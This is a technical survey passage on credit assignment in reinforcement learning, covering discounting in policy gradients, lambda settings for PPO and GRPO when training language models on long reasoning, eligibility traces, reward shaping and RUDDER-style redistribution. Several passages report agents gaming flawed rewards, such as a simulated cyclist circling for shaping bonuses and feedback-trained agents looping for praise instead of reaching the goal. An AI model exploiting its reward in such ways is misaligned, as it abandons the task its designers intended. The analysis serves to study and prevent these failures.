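Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, prove that the shortened update need not be the gradient of any function. In their example, the agent has to take the right action in one state to reach a second, where the right action earns 1. It takes the right actions with probabilities p₁ and p₂, which depend on separate parameters, θ₁ and θ₂. The average updates are:

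update to θ₁ = γ × p₂ × p₁(1 − p₁)

update to θ₂ = p₁ × p₂(1 − p₂)

If both came from the same objective, the first would change with θ₂ at the same rate as the second changes with θ₁. But the first rate is γ times the second, so they match only when γ = 1.

The mismatch appears when we add up the slopes along a path that returns to its starting point. With γ = 0.5, suppose we raise p₁ from 0.1 to 0.9, raise p₂ by the same amount, and then lower p₁ and finally p₂ to their starting values. The net gain is 0.32, whereas for a real objective it would be 0.

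An update that is not a gradient can still improve the policy. In this example, both parameters move towards the right actions. More generally, if every state has its own parameters, leaving out γᵗ multiplies each state's update by a positive number, so a small enough update raises the discounted return. Nota and Thomas also point out that one-step TD is not generally a gradient method, but it converges with linear critics under the conditions Tsitsiklis and Van Roy studied.

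When states share parameters, the shortened update can lead to the worst possible policy. In Nota and Thomas's second example, one parameter sets the probability of choosing action A over action B in every state. The agent passes through two states where its choice matters, and its choice in the second also determines a large reward on the following step:

| Policy | First reward | Second reward | Third reward | Total |
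|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | +1 | −2 | +100 | +99 |
| Always B | −1 | +2 | −100 | −99 |

With γ = 0, the discounted objective counts only the first reward, so A is better. A is also better with no discounting. The correct update would give the second state no weight, because its outer factor is 0. The shortened update gives both states full weight but uses only the immediate reward in each. A's immediate reward is 2 higher than B's in the first state and 4 lower in the second, so on average each update makes B more likely. The policy approaches always choosing B, the worst possible result under both objectives. The critic is exact, so changing λ would not help.

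Nota and Thomas distinguish this from ordinary short-sightedness. An agent with γ = 0.5 that takes a quick reward of 1 over a distant reward of 2 may disappoint its designer, but it is maximising the objective it was given. In the example with A and B, no reasonable objective favours B. They chose γ = 0 for simplicity, and any γ above 0.01 would correct this case. But they note that similar examples exist for γ of 0.99 or higher when episodes are long enough, and that neural networks routinely share parameters between states.

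One defence of the shortened update is that the goal is undiscounted reward, so no outer factor is missing. Schulman and colleagues, for example, aim to maximise total undiscounted reward and use γ only to reduce variance. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) similarly treats the update as an approximation, made by putting discounted action values into the policy gradient formula, and notes that researchers have often mistaken it for the gradient of the discounted objective. The approximation is good when an action's effects on reward fade within about 1/(1 − γ) steps. In the example with A and B, that horizon is a single step, and the reward of 100 comes later.

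Another defence is that such methods actually maximise average reward. This claim appears in the paper that introduced SAC, which cites a 2014 analysis by Thomas. Nota and Thomas reply that the analysis applies only to certain algorithms, in tasks that never end, and under an extra condition.

In an October 2026 revision, they also state that their proof covers only episodic tasks with exact action values and data from the current policy. This excludes updates that reuse stored experience or add a reward for randomness, as SAC does. PPO follows the gradient of a temporary objective built from each batch of data, which is consistent with the proof because that objective changes when the agent collects a new batch.

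Nota and Thomas reviewed the eight policy gradient algorithms in a popular software library, including PPO and SAC. All eight left out the outer factor, but only one of the original papers mentioned this, and two gave incorrect formulas for the gradient. Methods that leave it out still work well in practice, and Nota and Thomas say it is an open question why, especially in episodic tasks.

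## Training language models when reward comes at the end

In the previous section's main example, the better reward came 20 steps after the choice. A language model working on a competition problem may write 10,000 tokens before it gets any reward.

Each token the model writes is an action. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, so the current state and the new token determine the next state. After the last token, a verifier, usually a simple program, compares the final answer with the correct one and assigns the only reward. Developers usually set γ to 1, so a correct answer is worth the same however many tokens the model takes to reach it, and only λ reduces the credit that earlier tokens receive.

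If an answer has T tokens, GAE gives the final reward a direct weight of λ^(T−t) at token t. At PPO's usual setting of λ = 0.95, a token 100 places from the end directly receives less than 1 per cent of the reward, and the start of a long answer receives almost none. The setting comes from simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards accumulate over an episode and make the return noisy.

A perfectly accurate critic would make up for the lost credit, since its estimate would drop at the line of algebra where a solution went wrong. But the critic has to learn those estimates from one pass-or-fail result per answer. Models that reason at length also go back and correct earlier steps, so a partial answer is weak evidence of whether the finished one will be correct.

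### A critic that undervalues unfinished answers

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance trained a 32-billion-parameter model on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer.) The model received a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. With ordinary PPO and λ = 0.95, its answers became much shorter as soon as training began, and its accuracy fell. It ended up solving 5.6 per cent of the test problems.

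The verifier checked only the final answer, so the reward did not favour short responses. Yuan and colleagues traced the problem to the critic. Following common practice, they had started it as a copy of a reward model, a network that learns to score finished responses. Such a network tends to give unfinished responses low scores, and the shortest ones the lowest. The critic's estimates therefore rose as a response went on. Each rise was a positive TD error, and the earliest tokens got the largest advantages.

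Yuan and colleagues attribute the shortening to this pattern, but the pattern alone would not cause it. An error that depends only on the text so far cancels out on average, as any baseline does. The critic's later estimates cause the shortening because they depend on what the model writes next.

Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and is 200 tokens into a problem. It has a 20 per cent chance of being right if it answers now, for an average reward of −0.6, and a 60 per cent chance if it reasons for another 2,000 tokens, for an average of 0.2. The critic values all unfinished reasoning at −0.9. At λ = 0.95, the credit for continuing is about −0.9, because it depends almost entirely on the critic's estimates, and the real outcome has a weight of only about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁵. Stopping gets −0.6, because its reward arrives at once. The update therefore makes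 stopping more likely, although continuing scores higher on the specified objective. At λ = 1, continuing would get its actual average of 0.2.

To avoid starting with such a poor critic, Yuan and colleagues trained it before the policy. They froze the policy, had it generate answers, and trained the critic on the actual outcomes until it predicted them well. The collapse in length disappeared. The amount of pretraining also mattered. After 100 steps of policy training, the model solved 20.6 per cent of the AIME problems with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1 per cent with 100 and 25.1 per cent with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the longest run overfitted the critic.

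### Separate decay for critic and policy

PPO normally uses the same λ for the policy's advantages and the critic's training targets. When λ is 0.95, the target for an early token consists almost entirely of the critic's estimates for the next few dozen tokens. In the 101-state chain, credit moved back about 20 steps at each stage. At that pace, credit would take about 400 stages to reach the start of an 8,000-token answer. A critic network shares weights between tokens, so it may learn faster than a table, but its targets still depend heavily on its own errors.

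Yuan and colleagues therefore set λ to 1 for the critic, so that it learned directly from the final reward, and kept 0.95 as the standard setting for the policy. With this change and the pretrained critic, the AIME score rose from 5.6 to 41.9 per cent. Their higher reported score of 49.0 comes from a run that allowed twice as much text.

For comparison, they trained the same model with GRPO, a DeepSeek method that has no critic. GRPO samples several answers to the same problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It uses this result as the advantage for every token in the answer. GRPO scored 35.8 per cent with the shorter limit and 38.9 with the longer one.

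The policy scored higher with some decay than with none. With the critic's λ fixed at 1, the score was 29.4 per cent at a policy λ of 1, 41.9 at 0.99, 41.3 at 0.95 and 34.3 at 0.9. Yuan and colleagues conclude that noisy targets harm a critic, which fits a number to each state, less than noisy advantages harm a policy.

The evidence for separating the two λs is less clear. A run without the separation scored 29.4 per cent, but it matches the run with a policy λ of 1 on three of four measures, so both may have used λ = 1 throughout. If so, the lower score reflects a noisier policy update and is not evidence about decay in the critic's targets.

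Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) fill this gap in *VAPO*, a follow-up from the same company. Their full method scored 60 on AIME, but 33 without separate λs. They attribute the lower score to the reward decaying exponentially as it passes back through long answers.

DeepSeek's researchers found a similar sensitivity to λ when they trained a 16-billion-parameter model on MATH, a collection of competition problems. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ = 0.95 and came close to it with λ = 1. ByteDance's finding that a λ of 1 is too high for the policy can still hold, because PPO normally uses a single λ for both the policy and the critic. Raising it to 1 makes the policy's updates noisier, but it also stops the critic from depending on its own estimates. In DeepSeek's test, the change to the critic apparently helped more than the added noise hurt.

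Using separate λs for the critic and the policy does not make the policy update unbiased. Yuan and colleagues argue that any critic can be combined with any policy λ without adding bias, but their algebra removes only the critic's estimate for the current state. Its estimates for later states stay in the λ-return and depend on the token the model chose, so they can still bias the update. With a policy λ of 0.95, early tokens still get nearly all their credit from the critic, so the method works only as well as the critic does.

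### Matching the decay to the length of the answer

A fixed λ gives the final reward a reasonable weight in a short answer and almost none in a long one. *VAPO* introduced a rule that sets the policy's credit horizon, 1/(1 − λ), to a fixed fraction α of the answer's length L:

λ = 1 − 1/(αL)

The direct weight of the reward at the first token is then about (1 − 1/(αL))^L, which is close to e^(−1/α) for any length. *VAPO* used α = 0.05. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, published in August, used α = 0.4. The difference is larger than it looks:

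| Setting | 500 tokens: λ | Weight at first token | 10,000 tokens: λ | Weight at first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.95 | 7 × 10⁻¹² | 0.95 | 2 × 10⁻²²³ |
| Fixed | 0.99 | 0.7% | 0.99 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| α = 0.05 | 0.96 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.998 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| α = 0.4 | 0.995 | 8.2% | 0.99975 | 8.2% |

With α = 0.05, the reward directly reaches little more than the last part of an answer, and the critic still supplies nearly all the credit at the beginning. Even so, removing the rule lowered *VAPO*'s score from 60 to 45.

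The rule also stops λ from acting as a second discount on a choice made at the first token. Suppose the critic estimates every value as zero and a right answer earns 1. The model can write 500 tokens and be right half the time, or write 10,000 and be right 90 per cent of the time. With α = 0.4, the short answer gets an expected credit of 0.5 × 0.082 = 0.04 and the long one gets 0.9 × 0.082 = 0.07, so the ranking is correct.

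For the same choice at token 400, the rule wrongly gives more credit to finishing than to continuing. Finishing at token 500 puts the reward 100 tokens away at λ = 0.995, for a credit of 0.5 × 0.61 = 0.30. Continuing to token 10,000 puts it 9,600 tokens away at λ = 0.99975, for a credit of 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.08. The rule equalises the reward's weight at the start of each answer, but at every later point the reward still counts for less if more of the answer remains. Correcting this requires an accurate critic.

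Qi and colleagues focused on making the critic accurate enough. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve, so a sound training method should have brought its reward close to the maximum. PPO with λ = 1 improved at first and then collapsed. They replaced it with DPPO, a variant that limits the change in each token's probability rather than the ratio of the new probability to the old. With DPPO, training was stable at λ = 1 but unstable at 0.99, because the lower λ let the critic's errors into the policy's advantages.

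They kept λ = 0.99 as a stress test while they fixed the critic. Every reward was 0 or 1, but the critic's output was unbounded and it predicted values well outside that range. Restricting its output to between 0 and 1 stabilised training and let the reward approach its maximum. The instability at λ = 0.99 therefore came from the critic's errors, which the lower λ exposed.

The standard check on a critic was misleading when the targets used λ = 0.99. The critic seemed almost perfect even while training was unstable, because those targets contained its own earlier estimates. Qi and colleagues switched to the final reward as the target, which made training steadier and the check meaningful. They also stopped rescaling each batch of advantages to a standard size, because advantages should shrink as the policy approaches its best performance, and rescaling turns the remaining noise into large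 updates.

With the repaired critic, they compared three settings for the policy. A fixed λ of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but the score on AIME problems outside the training set rose and then fell. With λ = 1, that score did not decline, but training was slower. The length-adaptive rule gave the best compromise.

Their larger experiments show that a good λ achieves little with a poor critic. Their method and the critic-based baseline both used separate λs and the length-adaptive rule, and differed only in their method's bounded estimates and unscaled advantages. On one 30-billion-parameter model, the baseline stopped improving on AIME after the first 100 steps, while their method reached a substantially higher score. With only one sampled answer per problem, their method also matched or beat a group-based method that sampled 16. The evidence covers mathematics and tasks in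 which another model graded the answers against a written rubric.

### Whether decay makes answers longer or shorter

The collapse in the ByteDance experiment came from a bad critic. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) argues that λ itself also affects answer length. The paper considers an answer of T tokens with γ = 1 and a single reward at the end. The last TD error, R, is the reward minus the critic's final estimate. The paper assumes that R has the same sign as the reward and that every earlier TD error is no larger than ε.

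Each token's advantage includes R times a power of λ. In a long answer these powers add up to about 1/(1 − λ). Many PPO implementations then average over the answer's tokens, which divides the total by T. The loss, the quantity that training minimises, is proportional to minus this average:

loss ≈ −R/(T(1 − λ)) if λ is below 1

loss ≈ −R if λ = 1

With λ = 0.95 and a reward of R = −1, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.02 and one of 10,000 tokens has a loss of 0.002. With R = 1, answers of the same lengths have losses of −0.02 and −0.002. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that when λ is below 1, PPO favours long answers after a negative reward and short ones after a positive reward.

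The approximation is fragile for long answers because the earlier TD errors can add up to ε/(1 − λ), or 20ε at λ = 0.95, and this limit does not shrink as the answer gets longer. At 10,000 tokens, it equals the main term when ε is 0.0001. If a critic's estimate drifts by that much at every token, it moves by 1 over the whole answer, which is not unusual. Fatemi and colleagues expect ε to be small because a critic's output is bounded by design, but the standard critic that Qi and colleagues tested had no such bound.

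To test the theorem, Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four problems that it never solved, so every answer earned −0.5. The loss fell as the answers grew longer. The researchers present this as direct evidence that minimising the loss drives length, but the loss formula divides by the answer's length, T, so the loss would fall whenever answers got longer, whatever made them longer.

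Training can only change the probabilities of the tokens in an answer the model has already written, and cannot make that answer longer. The size and direction of those changes depend on the gradient, so the loss on a sampled answer does not show which answers the update favours.

Suppose the first token determines whether the model writes a wrong answer of 100 tokens or a wrong answer of 1,000, and the remaining tokens follow automatically. Both answers earn −1, so the objective is indifferent between them. The update raises the probability of whichever first token gets the less negative credit:

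| Critic | λ | Tokens in each answer | Loss: short | long | Credit to first token: short | long | Update favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | 1 | summed | 100 | 1,000 | −1 | −1 | neither |
| Zero everywhere | 0.99 | summed | 63 | 100 | −0.37 | −0.00004 | long |
| Zero everywhere | 1 | averaged | 1 | 1 | −0.01 | −0.001 | long |
| Zero everywhere | 0.99 | averaged | 0.63 | 0.10 | −0.0037 | −0.00000004 | long |
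| Exact | any | either | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | neither |

In the second row, the short answer has the lower loss, but the update favours the long one. In the third, the losses are equal and the update still favours the long one. The loss predicts the update's direction only in the fourth row, the case Fatemi and colleagues analysed. If both answers were right and earned 1, all the signs would flip, and the update would favour the short answer in the same three rows.

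So λ can create the preference they describe, but for a different reason. With an uninformative critic, λ shrinks a late penalty just as it shrank the delivery robot's late reward, so failing later looks better than failing now. An exact critic removes the effect. On the four unsolved problems, it would have predicted −0.5 at every token, making every TD error zero.

The third row involves no decay. The preference it shows comes from dividing by each answer's length, which gives every token in a long answer less weight. The paper that introduced Dr. GRPO, a variant without this division, had already identified the bias in GRPO. Fatemi and colleagues reply that a longer answer also adds terms to the numerator. That is true of the loss but not of the credit for a single token, so the division does bias that token's update.

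Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, studied the same bias in two methods that have no critic and no λ. They trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model with GRPO and with GSPO, which limits changes to the probability of a whole answer instead of each token, and changed only the loss between runs. Answers grew longer under GRPO and steadily shorter under GSPO. They explain that the pushes from right and wrong answers roughly balance under GRPO, but GSPO's limits discard more of the wrong answers, so the push towards short right answers dominates.

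Multiplying each answer's loss by its length cancels the division. With this change, accuracy on AIME 2024 was up to 6.9 percentage points higher than with GSPO. The training data also affected answer length. Under GSPO, answers became shorter when the model trained on one set of problems, but longer when Liu and colleagues added a harder set.

Fatemi and colleagues applied their theory by giving two reasoning models a second phase of PPO training on just eight problems that the models could sometimes solve. The smaller model's average answer length fell from 6,848 tokens to 3,119, while its average accuracy rose from 57.0 to 58.4 per cent. Its accuracy improved only on a set of multiple-choice science questions, and fell by 1.2 to 3.2 points on the three mathematics tests.

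This saving is useful but is weak evidence about λ. In a related experiment, answers also became shorter under GRPO. The rewards also favored brevity, because an answer without a final result in the required format, as when the model ran out of space, earned −1 instead of −0.5. And right answers were shorter than wrong ones even before this training. On one test, the smaller model's right answers averaged 3,518 tokens and its wrong ones 11,519, so even an unbiased method that made right answers more common would probably have reduced the average length.

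No experiment here separates the effects of the critic, λ and averaging on length. *VAPO* comes closest, although most of its comparisons concern accuracy. Starting policy training with an untrained critic cut the score from 60 to 11 and brought back the collapse in length. Averaging over each answer, instead of over all the tokens in a batch, lowered the score only to 53. In these comparisons, the critic's starting point affected the score far more than the averaging did, and removing the separate λs had an intermediate effect.

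### Traces without a critic

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit, whether it is part of a decisive step or only a comma. Two groups have tried to improve on this by adding an eligibility trace, still without a critic.

The previous section showed that with a critic fixed at zero, decay discounts the reward and nothing replaces the lost credit. Parthasarathi and colleagues' GRPO-λ avoids this by keeping the trace of past action gradients but replacing the TD error at every token with the answer's group advantage. With a real critic, the TD errors in an answer add up to the difference between the final reward and the critic's first estimate. GRPO-λ instead applies the full advantage at every token, so a 256-token answer counts it 256 times.

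A token therefore collects credit from its own step and from every step that follows, and early tokens end up with the most. For a 256-token answer with λ = 0.99, the weights on the advantage, before any averaging or limits on the update, are:

| Token | GRPO | Trace with one error at the end | GRPO-λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.08 | 92 |
| 100 places before the last | 1 | 0.37 | 64 |
| Last | 1 | 1 | 1 |

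So the decay has the opposite of its usual effect, and it can change which outcomes the update favours. Suppose that at its 40th token a model can either finish at token 50 or continue to token 250, and that both answers are right and have an advantage of 1. After dividing by length, GRPO gives the 40th token a credit of 0.02 for finishing and 0.004 for continuing. GRPO-λ gives it 0.21 for finishing and 0.35 for continuing. GRPO therefore reinforces the short answer more and GRPO-λ the long one, although both answers earn the same reward. If both answers are wrong, GRPO favours the long answer and GRPO-λ the short one.

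Parthasarathi and colleagues compared the methods on four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. GRPO-λ raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests by 1.2 to 5.8 percentage points. It also capped negative advantages at −0.1 to limit the penalty for wrong answers. They list this cap as a setting specific to GRPO-λ, so the gains may not come from the trace alone. The cap kept training steady but let the models move much further from their starting point than they did under GRPO. Answers were limited to 256 tokens, or 768 for the largest model, far shorter than the answers in the ByteDance experiments.

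They also tried a trace that gives the earliest tokens as much weight as the latest at each step. It always beat GRPO in training and sometimes beat the ordinary trace, so recency may not be what makes these traces work.

In *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), Mou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GRPO-λ without the cap. They measured how often at least one of 16 attempts at a problem was right. GRPO-λ scored about half a point lower than GRPO on a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 5.3 points higher on one with 4 billion. On an 8-billion-parameter model, its average over three tests was 1.4 points lower.

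Their own method, S-trace, changes two things. PPO and GRPO ignore a token's gradient once its probability has moved too far in one update, and in GRPO-λ this can also block the credit that would reach it from later tokens. S-trace lets that credit through from later tokens that are still within the limit. It also restricts this extra credit to the 20 per cent of tokens where the model was least certain what to write next, on the theory that these are the turning points in the reasoning. With λ = 0.9, such a token can collect up to ten times the weight of an ordinary one.

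S-trace beat GRPO by 1.8 points on the smallest model, 6.2 on the middle one and 2.6 on the largest, and its answers were shorter. But GRPO scored higher on AIME 2024 with the largest model, 69.6 to 58.6. Choosing the tokens at random instead of by uncertainty cut the middle model's score from 64.7 to 61.1, so part of the benefit comes from which tokens get the credit. Giving every token a trace made training unstable, and at λ = 0.99 the gradients grew to about 11 times their size under S-trace.

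Mou and colleagues suggest that answers become shorter because useless tokens accumulate near the end, where a trace gives tokens less weight than it does near the start. The reversed preference when answers are wrong may also contribute, since a trace then penalises continuing more than stopping, and wrong answers tend to be longer. Mou and colleagues did not test either explanation, and their experiments covered only mathematics and one family of models.

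## Spreading rewards over time by changing the rewards

An eligibility trace changes how strongly each error affects earlier estimates or actions, but it doesn't change the rewards. A designer can also spread credit by rewriting the rewards before the agent learns from them, so that one late reward becomes many smaller ones. Both approaches can use the same powers of λ, but in the second the agent maximises the rewritten rewards. If these rank policies differently from the original rewards, the designer has changed the specified objective, and a better critic or more episodes won't correct that.

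### Spreading back and spreading forward

Suppose γ is 1 and λ is 0.9. To spread rewards back, the designer replaces the reward at each step with a decayed sum of that reward and all later ones:

new reward at step t = rₜ + λrₜ₊₁ + λ²rₜ₊₂ + …

GAE gives an action this same quantity when the critic is fixed at zero, but it uses each sum only once, to update one action. An agent that treats the sums as rewards adds them up over the episode. A reward at step m then counts in full at step m, λ times at the step before, and so on back to step 0. Its total weight is:

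1 + λ + … + λᵐ = (1 − λᵐ⁺¹)/(1 − λ)

A reward of 1 at step 9 counts as 6.51, so it outweighs a reward of 3 at step 0. Decay makes the agent prefer to wait here, although it usually makes agents favor earlier rewards. If the agent could collect a reward of 1 at any step, waiting from step 0 to step 20 would raise the reward's weight from 1 to 8.9. With λ = 0.99 and m = 255, the same formula gives the weight of 92 that GRPO-λ puts on the first token of a 256-token answer.

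To spread rewards forward, the designer gives each step a decayed sum of past rewards, multiplied by 1 − λ:

new reward at step t = (1 − λ)(rₜ + λrₜ₋₁ + λ²rₜ₋₂ + …)

The factor 1 − λ makes each reward's shares add up to 1 if the episode goes on forever. If only k steps follow the reward, the agent receives only a fraction 1 − λᵏ⁺¹ of it.

| Outcome | Original total | Spread back | Spread forward |
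|---|---|---|---|
| 3 at step 0, which ends the episode | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 1 at step 9, which ends the episode | 1 | 6.51 | 0.1 |
| 1 at step 0, which ends the episode | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 at step 0, then 50 idle steps | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.498 |

With forward spreading, the agent loses nine-tenths of its last reward when it finishes, so it prefers a reward of 0.5 followed by a long wait to a reward of 1 that ends the episode. Two idle steps are enough to make the 0.5 count for more. The designer can correct this by delivering any remaining reward when the episode ends, so that every reward counts exactly once.

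### Potential-based shaping

That correction is an example of a general rule from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives each state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds this amount to the reward for each move:

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Without such a rule, extra rewards meant as hints can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on the 1999 paper, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 per move and earns 100 at the goal. If the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, a move forward and a move back together earn 2 − 1 = 1, so the bicycle does better to circle forever than to arrive. Randløv and Alstrøm's simulated cyclist did this in 1998, riding in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. If the extra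 3 instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each move towards the goal, a move back loses an extra 3, and the two moves total −2, as they did originally.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. In an episode of N steps, the agent gains γᵗΦ(Sₜ) when it arrives at state Sₜ and loses the same amount when it leaves. Everything cancels except the potentials of the first and last states:

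new return = old return − Φ(S₀) + γᴺΦ(S_N)

The agent's actions cannot affect Φ(S₀). If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the last term is zero. The return from a given starting state then changes by the same amount under every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

The requirement that the last state have a potential of zero is easy to overlook. In Grześ's counterexample, the agent chooses between two final states with rewards of 0 and 100 and potentials of 1,000 and 10. With shaping, the rewards become 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent picks the worse state whenever γ is above about 0.1. When a time limit cuts an episode short, the state where it stops also needs a potential of zero for that episode, even if it has a different potential when the agent passes through it.

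Forward spreading fails for the same reason. Each new reward equals the original reward plus the undelivered reward before the step, minus the undelivered reward after it. The potential is therefore minus the undelivered amount, if the state records that amount. When a reward of 1 ends the episode with 0.9 still undelivered, the final potential is −0.9 and the total reward is 0.1. Delivering the remaining 0.9 brings the potential to zero.

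Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make the agent learn a worse policy in some task. To rule that out, the designer would need to know more about the task.

Potential-based shaping affects how quickly the agent learns. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates as one that has the original rewards but starts with the potentials added to its value estimates. A good potential therefore has the same effect as starting with better value estimates. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is each state's true value under the best policy, which makes the best achievable return zero from every state.

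Reward shaping gives another way to understand GAE. If Φ is the critic's estimate V, the shaped reward is the TD error, so GAE adds up shaped rewards with a discount of γλ.

### Moving a reward without changing the total

Spreading rewards back to earlier steps is also safe if each reward's shares add up to 1. The new reward at each step then depends on what the agent does later, so it can't come from a potential that depends only on the present and the past. A different argument shows that this method is safe.

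*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) allows any redistribution of rewards that keeps the total for every episode the same. With γ = 1, a policy's expected return is the average of these totals, so every policy keeps its expected return and the best policies remain the best. *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) proves the same result for agents that see only part of the state.

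RUDDER chooses the shares with a recurrent neural network that reads an episode step by step and predicts its final return. Each step's new reward is the change in the prediction. In the umbrella problem, suppose the prediction starts at 0, rises to 0.8 when the agent takes the umbrella and stays there until the agent earns a reward of 1 at the end. Taking the umbrella then earns 0.8, the idle steps earn nothing and the last step earns the remaining 0.2.

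Without that last correction, the new rewards add up to the network's final prediction. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026), which reimplements RUDDER, notes that this prediction only approximates the true return. If the network overestimated the return for one kind of episode, those episodes would look better than they were, so the designer should add any difference between the true return and the prediction to the last step's reward.

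The guarantee also assumes that the agent maximises the undiscounted total. Suppose action A leads to a reward of 1 and action B to a reward of 2, both on the second step. A poorly trained network predicts a return of 3 right after A and 0 right after B, and the reward on the second step includes a correction for the error. A now earns 3 and then −2, while B earns 0 and then 2. The totals are still 1 and 2, but an agent that discounts the second step by γ values A at 3 − 2γ and B at 2γ. It therefore prefers A whenever γ is below 0.75, whereas with the original rewards it would prefer B for any γ above 0.

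Redistributing rewards can thus mislead a short-sighted learner even when it preserves every total. If the specified objective uses a γ below 1, the designer has to preserve the discounted total instead, and the agent has to use the same γ.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues want a redistribution that is safe even at γ = 0. They call a redistribution optimal if, after every step, the expected sum of the remaining rewards is zero. In the example, this means immediately rewarding A with 1 and B with 2. Their analogy is a watch repairer who must decide whether a repair is worth the cost before knowing the delivery cost. If the repairer adds the average delivery cost for that brand to the repair bill, the remaining costs average zero and only the immediate figure matters. In general, each step's expected reward must equal the change in action value from one step to the next. Action values depend on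 the policy, so the network has to keep learning as the agent improves.

"RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards" argues that potential-based shaping cannot reduce expected future reward to zero because it leaves the original late reward in place. That criticism applies to a fixed potential chosen in advance, but a potential equal to the current policy's values would also reduce expected future reward to zero. On the paper's artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned exponentially faster than TD(λ) and several shaping methods. Adding RUDDER to PPO also raised scores on Atari games, most clearly where rewards came late.

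Later methods choose the shares differently. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one method, IRCR, which spreads the return evenly over all the steps. This can still fail with a short-sighted learner. If the agent can take 1 now or earn 2 over 20 steps, IRCR turns the 2 into 0.1 per step, which is worth only 0.88 in total at γ = 0.9.

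*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) uses a graph of explanations to move rewards to the events that best explain them. It keeps the total reward the same but allows the learning algorithm to discount the new rewards, and the equal-totals argument does not cover that discounting. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) trains conversational agents with a potential that is zero before the first turn and after the last. The final turn gets the conversation's result minus the credit already given, so the rewards add up exactly to the result at γ = 1. The agents learn with PPO and GAE, so a policy λ below 1 could still act as an undeclared discount if the critic is poor. *RREDCoT* (2026) applies RUDDER's optimal redistribution to segments of a language model's reasoning.

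### Late feedback from a person

When a person trains an agent by pressing buttons for good and bad behaviour, the feedback arrives a fraction of a second late. By then, a fast robot may have taken several more actions. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, which divides the credit for each press among recent actions, in shares that add up to 1, based on how long people usually take to react.

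One version of TAMER treats a trainer's button press as feedback on something that happened between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds earlier, with every moment in that range equally likely. Suppose the agent acts every 0.8 seconds and the trainer presses a button 0.2 seconds after a new action begins. A fifth of the range falls within the new action, so that action gets 20 per cent of the credit and the previous one gets 80 per cent.

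TAMER uses these shares to learn a model of the feedback each action would get, then picks the action with the highest predicted feedback. It ignores later feedback, which is equivalent to setting γ to 0. This suits a trainer who considers an action's long-term effects before approving of it.

An agent that adds up human feedback over a longer horizon can learn to avoid the goal. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) found that 45 of 46 trainers in two earlier experiments gave more positive feedback than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. An agent can exploit this by repeating a loop of actions that earns net positive feedback, which Knox and Stone call a positive circuit, instead of reaching the goal and ending the episode. At γ = 0.99, a loop that earns 0.5 per step is worth about 50, which may be more than any route to the goal.

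They tested this with feedback models from 19 people who had taught an agent to drive a car up a hill. All 19 models led to the worst possible performance at γ = 1, and 18 did at γ = 0.99. The agents collected more predicted praise as they got worse at the task. But those people had trained an agent with γ = 0, and might have taught a more far-sighted one differently.

In a second experiment, trainers therefore worked with agents that used the γ under test. The agents had to cross a grid of 30 squares. Success fell as γ rose from 0 to 1, and 35 of the 42 trainers' feedback models contained a positive circuit. TAMER's division of credit did not cause the failures, because it preserves the total of each press, and that total was a poor objective however it was divided.

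Knox and Stone then changed the task so that reaching the goal returned the agent to the start without ending its feedback. The agent no longer lost future praise by finishing, and agents did well at every γ below 1. The more far-sighted agents, those with higher γ, had also learned more about the goal. When Knox and Stone blocked the best route, 9 of the 19 successfully trained agents with γ = 0.99 found another way, compared with 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values.

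The agents in that experiment constantly updated their estimates for every square, which is impossible in a large task. When Knox and Stone switched to an algorithm that mostly updated nearby squares, far-sighted agents did much worse, even when the task had no ending. They therefore recommend short-sighted learning for current applications and far-sighted learning for research.

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) question whether people's feedback depends only on the action. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog and compared ratings of the same mediocre move after different earlier behaviour. On a scale from −50 to 50, the average rating was 9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after moderate behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour. So people's ratings partly reflect whether an action improves on what the agent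 usually does, which is close to what an advantage measures.

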